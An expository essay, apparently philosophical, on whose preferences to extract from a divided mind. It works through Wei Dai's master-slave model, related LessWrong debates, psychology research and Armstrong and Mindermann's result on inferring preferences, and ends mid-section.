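# Whose preferences to extract from a divided mind: the master's, the conscious slave's, or a compromise

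## A simple agent with two parts, and three ways to say what it wants

Preference extraction means turning a mind's tangled wants into one consistent statement of what it prefers, for a person or a machine to act on. This looks manageable when a mind wants one thing at a time, or wants several things and knows how to weigh them. It gets harder when parts of the mind want different things, and harder still when one part doesn't know the other exists.

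A man who sincerely intends to stop drinking but keeps drinking shows what philosophers call akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Economists tend to be more suspicious of this idea, because they usually infer preferences from what people do rather than what they say ("revealed preference"), and this man drinks. Scott Alexander (2009), writing as Yvain in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, pointed out that the two camps can agree on all the facts, including that the conscious mind produces the talk and the unconscious mind produces the action. They differ over which of the two to call real, and so over which one deserves sympathy. One of his examples is a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV. More observation of her habits won't settle whether she is a conservationist with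 a weakness for cars or a car lover who likes to sound green.

Several people on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, hoped to "extract" or "extrapolate" human preferences into a well-defined and rational form. Wei Dai (2009), in a post there titled *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, described an imaginary agent much simpler than a person. He asked what their procedures for extracting preferences would output for this agent, and whether the output would match our intuitions about what it wants.

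### How the agent works

The agent consists of two sub-agents, which are parts of a mind described as having their own goals. One of them, the master, represents the unconscious parts of a human mind. Its terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake, are health, sex, status and power. (An instrumental value is something an agent wants only because it leads to something else, as most people want money.) Dai supposes that a fairly simple utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much the master wants it, would capture all four. The master may switch strategy when circumstances change, but its terminal values never change.

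The slave represents the conscious parts of the mind. It chooses all of the agent's actions and does all of its talking. The master can't act directly, so it has to work through the slave, which it can do in two ways.

Pleasure and pain are the cruder of these. When the slave finds something tasty to eat, the master rewards it with pleasure. The slave doesn't know where the pleasure comes from. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings seem to follow certain events, and it learns to anticipate them.

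The master can also perform what Dai calls surgery on the slave's terminal values. The slave always wants pleasure and always wants to avoid pain. Anything else that it wants for its own sake, the master put there and can take out again. A master that sees an opening for status in mathematics can make the slave obsessed with number theory. Later, if politics looks like the better route, the slave has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it ought to go into politics and philanthropy. From the inside this doesn't feel like obeying an order. It feels like a change of heart, or like growing up. (Dai added in a comment that he had Bertrand Russell in mind here, and that he now felt much more empathy with people who drop their old interests for political and social causes late in life.)

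Dai's master is a part of the individual's own mind that can watch the conscious part and respond to it. Some of his readers took it to be natural selection, which shaped the brain and favors only what makes more copies of genes. The difference matters because a part of somebody's own brain might have a claim on our sympathy, but hardly anyone thinks evolution does. Dai also let his readers assume that the slave is conscious and the master isn't, though he remarked that nobody can be certain of this in real life. The master might be conscious but unable to speak.

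Dai says outright that the model ignores akrasia, and the toy agent never suffers from it because the slave alone selects actions, so the agent always does what its conscious part currently thinks best. Accounting for the drinker requires a different model, such as the one in Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010). In its simplest version, the unconscious part also controls actions, and the conscious part controls only speech. Such an agent would soon become known for never meaning what it said, so Alexander has the unconscious part give way from time to time, when the benefit of looking sincere outweighs the loss. The difference matters a lot to anyone who relies on revealed preferences, because the day-to-day behaviour of Dai's agent shows what the slave wants, while that of Alexander's agent mostly shows what the master wants.

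### Four human traits

Dai offered the model partly as an explanation of some odd features of human preference.

Most people like pleasure but would refuse to be "wire-headed", that is, to have a device stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly for the rest of their lives. Many find it hard to say why. In the toy agent, the slave can't see the reason for its refusal. A wire-head has little chance of sex, status or power, so the master has given the slave a terminal value against becoming one.

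The agent also says that it loves mathematics for its own sake and isn't after status. It is sincere, because the slave does the talking and knows nothing of the master's ambitions. Alexander adds that this arrangement might benefit a mind with selfish aims, since most people are terrible liars and the part that speaks doesn't have those aims.

The agent can also be corrupted by power. Before it has any, it can honestly claim to want power only for altruistic reasons. Once it has gained power and secured its position, it often gives up its altruism. On Dai's account, the altruism was genuine for as long as it served the master, though an onlooker suspects that the agent was a hypocrite all along.

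The last trait is the variety of things people care about, such as abstract art, sports, model trains and astronomy, and the way these interests come and go. Dai compared his explanation with an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who had asked in *Thou Art Godshatter* why humans don't simply want as many descendants as possible, given that natural selection favours nothing else. Yudkowsky's answer was roughly that reward signals evolved long before brains that could plan. An animal can't foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it breed in spring, so selection produced animals that enjoy fat. When planning brains evolved, they planned for the existing rewards, and people ended up wanting sugar, sex, friends and music whether or not these led to children. This explains why humans have many values, but Dai observed that it doesn't explain why interests differ so much between people or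 why they can shift for no apparent reason. A master that keeps redirecting the slave to wherever it can gain status would explain both, though one of Dai's readers doubted that mathematics brings enough people enough status for a master to instil an interest in it.

None of this is strong evidence that people have masters. Dai was looking for an agent with human-like features, so the resemblance is unsurprising. But his question depends very little on whether the model is accurate. Anyone who claims to have a procedure for finding out what a person wants should be able to say what it would do with a far simpler mind whose parts and goals are all specified in advance. If the procedure fails on that mind, it is unlikely to work on a person.

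### Why anyone would want to extract preferences

Dai suggested one modest use for the toy agent, which is that people might think about it to make their own preferences more rational. For example, someone torn between mathematics and politics might want to know which she really cares about.

However, the proposals Dai was testing had a bigger intended use. Commenters under his post soon began arguing about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The underlying aim is still current. In the essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), the starting point of AI alignment is the question of how to make a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgement of its human operators. One natural way is to give the machine an account of what the operators value. The account has to settle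 their inner conflicts somehow, because the machine will act on it either way.

Dai gives a case in which this goes wrong for the master. Suppose the slave is going through an altruistic phase and knows how to program. It writes an AI with altruistic goals and runs it before the master has had a chance to delete the altruism. The master can ordinarily correct the slave by operating on it again, but that won't change an AI that is already running. Even if the slave loses all interest in altruism the next morning, the AI will keep pursuing altruistic goals, and the master will have lost everything it had been steering towards.

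A helpful AI could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it examined the number theorist, found the master's underlying goals, and began helping the man gain status and power. He would protest, sincerely, that he had never wanted either.

### Three answers

So whose preferences should the procedure return? Dai saw at least three possibilities.

One way is to take "the preferences of both the master and the slave as one individual agent". Dai argues that in practice this yields the master's values, though it appears to give each part a share. Any mind contains many subroutines, small processes that each handle a subgoal. Viewed in isolation, a subroutine seems to value its subgoal for its own sake, but nobody would list that subgoal among the whole mind's true preferences. At the level of the whole agent, the slave looks like another subroutine. Its love of number theory exists because it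 serves status, which would make it an instrumental value of the agent, even if it feels ultimate to the slave.

Another option is to take the preferences of the slave alone. The obvious reason is that the slave is conscious. If only conscious beings matter morally, then the master matters no more than a thermostat does. Dai also mentions that the slave is in charge from day to day and could conceivably overthrow the master, as the programmer with the altruistic AI does. That looks like a different sort of reason, since the power to overthrow someone doesn't by itself make your preferences the right ones to follow.

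The remaining option is to treat the master and the slave as separate individuals and extract a compromise between their preferences, or an aggregate of them. Dai thought this best represented the position of Robin Hanson, an economist whose writings had largely inspired the model, but he admitted that he wasn't sure he understood the rationale and invited someone to explain it. This option also raises a technical worry, because extraction was meant to produce a consistent ordering and, as *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* points out, many ways of combining several agents' preferences fail to do so.

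The one-agent answer and the compromise differ in how many individuals they recognize, though they are easy to confuse because both mention the master and the slave together. On the one-agent view, there is a single party, and the slave's wants matter only so far as they serve that party's ends, whereas a compromise needs two parties who can each lose something.

### Four futures for one mathematician

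A numerical example makes the three answers easier to compare. In one agent of Dai's kind, the slave currently loves mathematics, but the master will soon turn it to philanthropy. The agent has four possible futures: high political office, a life of mathematics that nobody reads, a respected professorship, and giving money away anonymously. The table gives invented scores for each part, from 0 for the future it likes least to 10 for the one it likes best.

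| Future | Master | Slave, while it loves mathematics | Slave, after the turn to philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High office | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Obscure mathematics | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Respected professorship | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Anonymous giving | 1 | 2 | 10 |

For simplicity, suppose pleasure and pain are the same in all four futures. The slave's two columns then differ only because the master has changed the slave's other terminal values. The master's column is the same before and after that change.

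The scores in between also have a definite meaning if we read each column as a utility function in the usual decision-theory sense, where the numbers represent which gambles an agent would accept. The master gives the professorship a 6, so it is indifferent between a certain professorship and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of high office and a 40 per cent chance of obscure mathematics (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6). The slave that loves mathematics gives the professorship a 7, so it would give up a certain professorship for a lottery between the same two outcomes only if the chance of obscure mathematics were above 70 per cent.

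This reading fixes what the numbers mean within a column, but not how to compare one column with another. The master's 10 for high office and the slave's 10 for obscure mathematics each mark a favourite, but they don't show that the two parts care equally. Adding a master's point to a slave's point therefore requires an assumption that isn't in the table.

The table also shows why the master would perform surgery on the slave. The master made the slave love mathematics in the hope of a professorship, which is worth 6 to the master. But the slave chooses the actions, and it prefers to do mathematics in obscurity, which is worth 0 to the master. Making the slave love philanthropy instead helps only a little if all four futures stay open, because the slave would choose anonymous giving, which is worth 1 to the master. Now suppose the mathematician has no fortune to give away, so anonymous giving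 is ruled out. A slave that loves mathematics would still choose obscure mathematics, but a philanthropic slave would choose high office, where it could do some good, and the master would get 10 instead of 0.

Dai's third trait follows almost directly from the numbers. If holding office puts a fortune within reach, anonymous giving becomes possible again, and the philanthropic slave prefers it to office by 10 to 6. Left alone, the slave would resign and start giving the money away, and the master would drop from 10 to 1. The master therefore does best by deleting the slave's altruism first, which will look to everyone else as if power had corrupted a good man.

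### Tests for an answer

One of Dai's readers replied that there is no objectively right way to extract preferences, and that whoever does the extracting takes whatever preferences they want. That may be true, but the choice can still be careless, and the way Dai set up the problem suggests four tests for any answer.

An answer shouldn't depend on accidents of timing, which was Dai's own objection to taking the slave's preferences. If the procedure were run on the mathematician the week before the surgery, the result would be a person who lives for theorems, and two weeks later it would be a person who lives to give. The slave learned nothing in between that would justify the difference. Dai thought this randomness "seems wrong", particularly when so much may depend on the result.

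An answer should also count whatever matters morally. Alexander held that only the conscious mind matters morally. If he is right, an answer may leave out the master without wronging anyone, but if unconscious wants have some moral weight of their own, leaving them out wrongs someone, or at least part of someone. This test doesn't decide between the two views, but it does rule out dropping a part of the mind merely because that part is awkward to include or can't complain.

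A third requirement is that someone could compute the answer from facts about the agent, such as how its parts work and what it does. Dai addressed his challenge to people who wanted to write algorithms, and an algorithm can't follow the agent's true self without a way to find it. The toy agent makes this requirement look easier to meet than it is, because Dai tells us what the master wants, and we have no such list for a human mind. A compromise also needs further facts, including some way to weigh the master's points against the slave's.

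Finally, the agent should still accept the answer after learning it. The slave doesn't normally know that it has a master, and it might stop wanting much of what it now wants if it found out. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if he told the slave about the master and asked it what should be done. Dai replied that he didn't know and was asking the same thing. The test is for endorsement, which means standing behind a desire on reflection rather than merely having it. If the agent disowns a statement of its preferences as soon as it understands where the statement came from, that is a reason to doubt the statement, though not a conclusive one, because any objection we hear from this agent comes from the slave.

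## Checking whether each part has preferences

A compromise between two parts of a mind makes sense only if both parts want something. Dai specified what the master and the slave each wanted in his toy agent. Nobody can do that for a human mind, and many things behave as if they had goals without having any. A river reliably flows to low ground and a heart beats faster during exercise, but neither wants anything. Anyone extracting preferences from a real person therefore needs some way to tell whether a part of the mind has preferences or only behaves as if it did.

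### The button tests

Alexander proposed a test for preferences in 2011, as part of an argument that people shouldn't negotiate with their unconscious minds. In the test, a person is offered two buttons. The delivery button brings about whatever the person seems to want, and the removal button takes away the desire for it. Someone with a real preference should press the delivery button and refuse the removal button, since people who stop wanting something usually stop working towards it.

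Alexander's example of a failure was the temptation to eat a cookie in front of him while on a diet. If the cookie weren't there, and he had a button that would teleport one from the store into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He wouldn't hesitate to press a button that removed the temptation. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset to realize later that he had eaten one fewer cookie. He concluded that he had an urge that depended on having a cookie in view, but that no part of his brain was trying to bring about a state in which cookies get eaten.

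By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one. He would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he wouldn't become an astronaut. If somebody distracted him until he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry. Alexander thought that conscious goals like this behave "to some degree" as genuine preferences. He qualified the claim because many people believe that helping others is the most important thing in life but give away much less than half of their income.

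One commenter offered heroin as a counterexample. An addict whose dealer disappears will think up new ways to get the drug, and may be very inventive, rather than just repeat what worked last time. Unlike the desire for the cookie, this desire persists when the drug is out of sight and can draw on all of the addict's intelligence. Yet many addicts don't regard it as their own. Another commenter said he would gladly press a button that removed a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved, whereas someone who wanted peace on earth would never accept losing that desire as a solution. The desire for heroin therefore passes the test of whether someone will find new ways to satisfy it, but fails the test of whether he would refuse to have it removed.

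The comments also included a harder case, a man who hated his own procrastination but avoided trying the techniques he read about for overcoming it because he feared they might work. A desire he disowned seemed to be resisting its own removal. Alexander conceded in the discussion that his model was too simple and said he would have to think about it further.

One problem with the removal test is that it doesn't specify who presses the button. When the dieter gets rid of his craving, we learn that he doesn't want it, but not that whatever produces the craving has no preferences. Your neighbour might press a button that removed your desire to practise the trumpet, but this is hardly evidence that you have no preferences about trumpets. The procrastinator is interesting because the part of him that he disowns seems to have some control over what he does.

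The answers also change with circumstances. One reader noted that he might disown his desire to browse a website for fun while preparing for a job interview, and welcome it once the interview was over. The boy's anger may be poor evidence of a preference. Another reader remarked that a machine that cared only about making paperclips wouldn't get angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories, but it would certainly have wanted the paperclips they would have made. Anger might mainly be a way to influence other people.

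### Trying the buttons on Dai's agent

The slave in the toy agent passes both tests. While it loves mathematics, it scores a life of obscure mathematics at 10, so it would press a button to get that life. It would refuse a button that replaced its love of mathematics with philanthropy. A philanthropic slave would give its money away, or run for office if it had no money, and the current slave scores these futures at 2 and 0. Its love of mathematics is still a preference even though the master could remove it tomorrow.

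The master can't press a button itself, but it can get the slave to press one by giving it a suitable terminal value. It would instil a passion for public service if the button led to high office, or a horror of pressing the button if doing so threatened the master's chances of status, much as Dai supposed it does with wire-heading. The master therefore passes too, but only because Dai has told us how it would respond. An experimenter who watched the man refuse to press a button would naturally attribute the refusal to the conscious person who explained it.

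An agent can also pass the tests without showing exactly what it wants. Alexander describes a robot that shoots a laser at blue things. Observers assume it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but it doesn't shoot a projector that is producing blue holograms. *Secrets of the eliminati* contrasts this robot with an AI whose goals are lines in a computer program. Nothing in the robot's program looks like a goal, and people see one only when they generalize roughly from what the robot does in a few situations.

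One commenter proposed replacing the original robot with one that plans ahead, but that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and prefers fewer blue ones. The new robot behaves just like the original and has something much more like a preference, but it isn't clear what that preference amounts to in a world that isn't a grid of coloured cells. A human want like "status" may be unclear in the same way, if the unconscious part of the mind responds to something much cruder, such as smiling faces.

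### Little people and dead masters

Some of Dai's readers thought he was wrong to treat the unconscious part as an agent. In the comments on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a LessWrong member called pjeby objected that the model replaces a human being with two homunculi, little people inside the head whose choices are supposed to explain the person's choices. The explanation fails because the choices of both homunculi then need explaining too.

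He also thought that Dai had drawn the line between the parts in the wrong place. In his view, the machinery that learns from pleasure and pain belongs to the unconscious, while the conscious part mostly watches, reasons in the abstract and talks. He compared the conscious part to a graphics chip, except that it tends to take credit for what the rest of the machine does. Animals lack this part and still manage most of what humans do. But wanting something in the abstract requires symbols, which pjeby placed almost entirely in the conscious part, so he doubted that the unconscious could want things the way Dai's master does. He thought that asking whose preferences are the real ones was a confusion caused by our tendency to see agents everywhere.

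Another reader answered that Dai was asking a moral question about a simplified agent, not trying to model a human. That is a fair defence of the thought experiment, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the answer to people. That application worried pjeby, who warned against drawing moral conclusions from this kind of model.

The homunculus objection is more serious the more the parts have to do. Scientists routinely explain clever systems by much simpler parts, and Dai's master seems simple in some ways, since it has four fixed goals and cannot speak. But it also has to notice that politics has become a better route to status than mathematics, predict what a philanthropic slave would do, and work out when it can safely delete the slave's altruism. Those tasks take roughly the intelligence of a whole person, and the objection is to explaining a person by a part that is about as intelligent.

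Yudkowsky had a different objection. He found the metaphor easier if he thought of a human as a slave with no master, and wrote, "We are slaves with dead masters." If the master is natural selection, it did have a single coherent purpose, but it isn't present in anybody's head to pursue it. *Thou Art Godshatter* uses contraception as an example. People have no instinctive revulsion to condoms, and their brains don't check whether sex could lead to a child before they feel pleasure. A living master that wanted descendants would surely have prevented this. Selection left us with drives that often make little sense outside the environment that produced them.

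He concluded from this that the dead hand isn't smart, so if you plan how to fight it, it won't make plans against you. He regarded unconscious influences as such a critical part of the slave that you could no more remove them than the cerebellum, but he felt no obligation to treat them as a separate person.

Dai replied that he had meant the master to represent unconscious parts of the mind, as the post said. He also asked what, if there was no master, was rewarding and punishing the slave and changing its interests without its awareness "in an apparently purposeful way".

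The case for a master depends largely on whether the changes are purposeful. Yudkowsky and Dai agree that unconscious processes shape what people consciously want. A master must also be able to respond to circumstances in pursuit of a stable goal. Pain suggests that we don't have such a master, or at least not one with full control. Dai's master can use pain as it likes, but one of his readers pointed out that real pain doesn't switch off whenever this would help the sufferer's status, such as during torture.

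The same reader offered an explanation for obsession with mathematics that assumes less purpose. Stone-age humans lived in very different habitats, so a child might need to become skilled at digging in one place and at hunting whales in another. A general mechanism that makes people fascinated by whatever their society encourages would help in both places. In a modern society that praises mathematicians, it would produce mathematicians, including some who get no status from mathematics. Such a mechanism can change a person's interests without their noticing, and it doesn't need a plan to do so.

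### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have tested for unconscious goals in experiments. John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001), in *The Automated Will*, had students solve a word-search puzzle that contained either neutral words or words about achievement, such as "win" and "strive". The students who had found the achievement words then did better on other puzzles, although they didn't seem to connect the two tasks. In another experiment, the researchers told students over an intercom to stop working and filmed them with a hidden camera. Of those who had seen the achievement words, 57 per cent kept working, compared with 22 per cent of the others. We would expect this persistence if the words had given the students a goal.

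Other researchers have had trouble getting such results. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated the work on puzzle performance with 98 people. They found no effect, and the averages differed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. They tried again with 66 people and a five-minute delay, which had strengthened the effect in the original work, and again found no effect. They didn't repeat the intercom experiment.

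Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, which combined 352 measured effects from 133 studies. On average, seeing words related to an action or goal changed behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, and the effect was larger when people valued the goal more. The analysis found little sign that journals had favoured positive results, but methods for detecting this bias are imperfect, so the failed direct replications are still important evidence.

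Even if the effect is real, the goals it produces are very different from those of Dai's master. A student who picks up a goal from a word puzzle and drops it within the hour hasn't acquired a fixed terminal value, and most students would endorse wanting to do well. The experiments bear on whether people can pursue a goal without noticing, but they don't show that a separate part of the mind has goals the conscious part would disown.

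The evolutionary psychologist Kurzban argues in *Hypocrisy* that the brain consists of specialized systems, some of which conflict. For example, one likes cheeseburgers and another likes to be healthy. Since no single system produces everything a person says and does, he considers it virtually certain that a person's words and actions will contradict each other at some point. This supports the idea that a mind has parts, but it gives no reason to stop at two, and a system that likes cheeseburgers is much simpler than a master that plans a career.

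William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011), in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception*, went further, proposing that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A liar has to keep track of the truth while hiding it, and may give himself away by looking nervous. Someone who believes his own story avoids both problems, and if others find out it is false, they may treat him more leniently than they would a liar.

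Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception*, with 688 people across two experiments. After a difficult mental task, the researchers told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident about their performance, even in private. The researchers also gave people somewhat unreliable feedback, which raised some people's confidence for reasons unrelated to their ability. They found that this higher confidence made people more persuasive.

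So the arrangement Dai described, in which a sincere speaker serves an aim he doesn't know about, seems to have advantages. But the participants all knew about the money, and a simple bias that makes people more confident when confidence pays could explain the results without a second agent that had decided to mislead them.

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden store of unconscious beliefs, motives and desires. He thinks the brain improvises reasons and preferences as it needs them, guided by what it has improvised before. One of the findings he relies on is choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used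 sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually explained the choice without apparent difficulty.

If Chater is right, the human mind has no master, but it may not have much of a slave either, because the conscious part also improvises its account of its own desires. The photograph results don't establish anything that strong. Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, and someone who can't remember a trivial choice may still have wanted children for twenty years. The results do undermine the habit of treating a fluent explanation as evidence of a preference, a habit that favours the slave because it is the part that gives all the explanations.

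### Three ways the brain values things

Neuroscientists who study choice often divide the mind differently. On LessWrong in 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, described an account taken from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. On this account, at least three brain systems assign values to the available options, and a final circuit uses all of these values to choose.

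The model-based system learns what leads to what, then searches possible courses of action for the best one. This makes it flexible, but it needs a lot of computation. The model-free system needs less because it stores only how well each action has turned out in the past, not what the outcome was. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then learns elsewhere that the cheese has become poisonous. A model-based system can work out that the lever is no longer worth pressing, but a model-free system still has a high value stored for the lever, so it favours pressing it until further experience lowers that value.

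Dayan's remaining system, the Pavlovian one, automatically makes animals approach good things and withdraw from bad ones. Wayne Hershberger (1986) showed how rigid this can be by making food recede when chicks approached it and come closer when they moved away. The chicks had to retreat to eat, but they kept running towards the food.

Muehlhauser tentatively suggested that on reflection he might accept an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences as his own values. He would reject the outputs of the other two systems as approximations that evolved because full planning takes too much computation. The idea appeals to anyone extracting preferences because, although people don't choose as if they had a single consistent utility function, perhaps one part of them does, and the inconsistency comes from the other parts. He admitted that nobody knew whether the model-based system used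 anything like a coherent utility function.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it would be so convenient. He imagined someone keeping only the consistent part and then discovering that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One reader worried about a gap between wanting and liking. If much of our enjoyment comes from habits and instincts, we might not enjoy a world designed around our considered plans, even though we wanted it. Muehlhauser thought that, on reflection, we would redesign our minds so that getting what we wanted gave us pleasure. That may be so, but the redesign would change the person to fit the extracted preferences. Another reader pointed out that natural selection had acted only on the combined output of the three systems. The planner might therefore have faults that the others correct, so there is no reason to expect good results from it alone.

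Another problem with keeping only the planner is that it needs something to plan for. A rat can work out that pressing a lever will get it cheese by searching through the consequences, but the search doesn't make cheese good. A later commenter compared the three systems with a theory by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. On this comparison, the model-based system belongs to the learning subsystem, and the basic signals of good and bad come from the steering subsystem, which roughly corresponds to the Pavlovian system. If that is right, Yudkowsky's joke was close to the truth, and rejecting the Pavlovian system would discard the source of the values that the planner was trying to satisfy.

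The division is also less certain than it seemed in 2012. Much of the human evidence for it comes from a two-stage game. A player chooses one of two symbols, each of which usually leads to its own second set of options but occasionally to the other symbol's set. Suppose the player chooses a symbol, lands on the unusual set and wins. A model-free learner will repeat the first choice because it came before a win, while a model-based learner will switch to the other symbol because it leads to the winning set more often. People's choices seemed to mix the two.

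Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020), in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, gave players more detailed instructions and found that the model-free influence mostly disappeared. They also showed that a player who only plans, but has misunderstood the game, can make choices that look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning*, warned more generally against sorting all learning into these two types. The labels are still useful for describing different computations, but they are a weak basis for dividing a person into three parts and counting the preferences of only one.

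The three systems also don't correspond to the master and the slave. Dai's master has fixed values and plans cleverly. On Dayan's account of the brain, the Pavlovian system has the most rigid values, but it can't work out that it should back away from food to eat it, and the planning happens elsewhere. This fits Yudkowsky's dead masters rather better than a living one.

### What behaviour can't reveal

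In the misunderstood game, two quite different accounts of the players' minds fitted their choices equally well, which is an example of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that no amount of observation would settle such cases, even if we knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation.

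They describe a person by three things. A policy, π, specifies the action the person takes in each situation. A reward function, R, specifies how good each action is for the person in each situation. A planner, p, contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes, and turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π. An observer can see π and wants to recover R, but many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

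Every reward function can fit any policy. If the observed policy is π, one possible planner produces π regardless of the reward function it receives. This planner is compatible with a person who loves mathematics, a person who hates it, and a person who cares only about something else. This is a problem for a machine designed to help that person. Its regret is the difference between what the best policy would have achieved for the person and what the machine's policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because the observed policy is compatible with all of them.

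The obvious reply is that these explanations are silly, and we should prefer simpler ones. Occam's razor usually rescues us from absurd theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and they find that some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest available. They give three examples:

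| Planner | Reward function | The resulting picture of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward function | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π specifies, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what it does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π specifies, 0 for anything else | Perfectly irrational, and hates everything it does |

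Any program that describes the person must already contain enough information to produce π, and each of these pairs needs only a few more lines. A sensible description probably needs much more, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, looking at the last digits of their own social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include such details, and it also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and sometimes within one person from day to day.

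Favoring simpler explanations of behavior can't even distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. A planner p and a reward function R together produce a policy. A reversed planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p given −R produces the same policy as p given R. The reversed pair is barely more complicated than the original.

This part of the result holds for any reasonable programming language. The restriction is needed because a contrived language could express the sensible description in a single character. The claim that sensible descriptions are more complicated than absurd ones is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it from the evidence about human biases, but they call it a conjecture because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible description.

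Their proofs concern one planner with one reward function, but they apply quite directly to the master. If we treat the surgeries as the master's actions, its policy specifies which values it will give the slave in each situation. Even if we could observe every surgery, we could make any goal fit them by choosing a suitable planner. The mathematician's master wants office most and obscure mathematics least. A reversed master would have scores of 10 minus the ordinary master's, so it would want obscure mathematics most and office least, but it would always perform the surgery that leads to its worst outcome. When the mathematician has no fortune to give away, a slave that loves mathematics will choose obscurity and a philanthropic slave will choose office. Both masters therefore make the slave philanthropic, the ordinary one because it wants office and the reversed one because office is its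 worst outcome. No behaviour distinguishes them, but an AI that worked for the ordinary master would put the man in office, while one that worked for the reversed master would keep him out of it.

The problem is worse with a real person, because nobody sees the surgeries. An observer sees a man give up number theory and run for office. A hidden master may have redirected him towards status, he may always have wanted status and been slow to notice that theorems weren't bringing him any, or he may have changed his mind. These explanations differ in which parts of his behaviour they attribute to goals and which to mistakes, and in how many sets of goals they assume.

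People make these judgements about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observation could supply them. The button tests illustrate this. What a man would do if offered a removal button is just another part of his policy, so it can't by itself separate his goals from his errors. We learn something from it only by adding a rule, such as that a person doesn't really want anything he would be glad to stop wanting. The rule seems sensible for cookies but doubtful for the unconscious, which may never get to answer the question.

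Looking inside the brain gives us more evidence about preferences than behaviour alone. One of Dai's readers suggested that two agents with different preferences might behave identically in every situation, because their preferences depended on how they worked inside. If the brain contains machinery that predicts and compares consequences, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis that its planner ignores them altogether. But another reader, Mitchell Porter, had already observed that a physical description of the world doesn't contain any preferences, so someone has to decide which parts of the machinery to call goals. Dai makes that decision himself in the toy agent by stipulating that the master wants health, sex, status and power.

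## Taking the preferences of the master

Dai's case for the master is that the slave is only a subroutine. A chess program might contain a routine that looks for chances to capture pieces, but captures aren't among the aims of the whole program, which will give up its queen if that wins the game. On Dai's argument in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, the slave's love of mathematics has the same standing as the captures. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

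1. The master gave the slave its interests, such as mathematics, because they would serve the master's own goals.
2. When one part of a mind gives another part a goal for this reason, the part that receives it is a subroutine, and the goal isn't among the true preferences of the whole mind.
3. So the slave's interests aren't among the agent's true preferences.
4. The other goals in the agent are the master's, so the master's values are the agent's terminal values.

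The argument has a gap, because the slave also wants to feel pleasure and avoid pain, and the master didn't give it those wants by surgery. A defender of the master can answer that pleasure and pain are only the master's means of controlling the slave, so those wants don't count either. That is a bolder claim than the one about mathematics, since a procedure based on it would treat the man's pain only as a means of control.

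### The same answer every week

For the mathematician, following the master's preferences means choosing high office, or the professorship if office isn't available, both before and after the turn to philanthropy.

An AI working for the master also makes a consistent choice when there is risk. Suppose an AI can either secure the professorship or run the man for office, with a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance that he ends up doing obscure mathematics. The campaign is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to the master and the professorship 6, so an AI working for him would run the campaign both before and after the surgery. While the slave loves mathematics, the campaign is worth only 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 to it and the professorship 7, so an AI working for the slave would refuse the gamble. After the surgery, the campaign is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 to the slave and the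 professorship 2, so the same AI would accept.

The master's preferences therefore pass the test of timing, because Dai gave the master values that never change. We learn little from this about whether anything in a human mind is as stable.

### What people do and what they say

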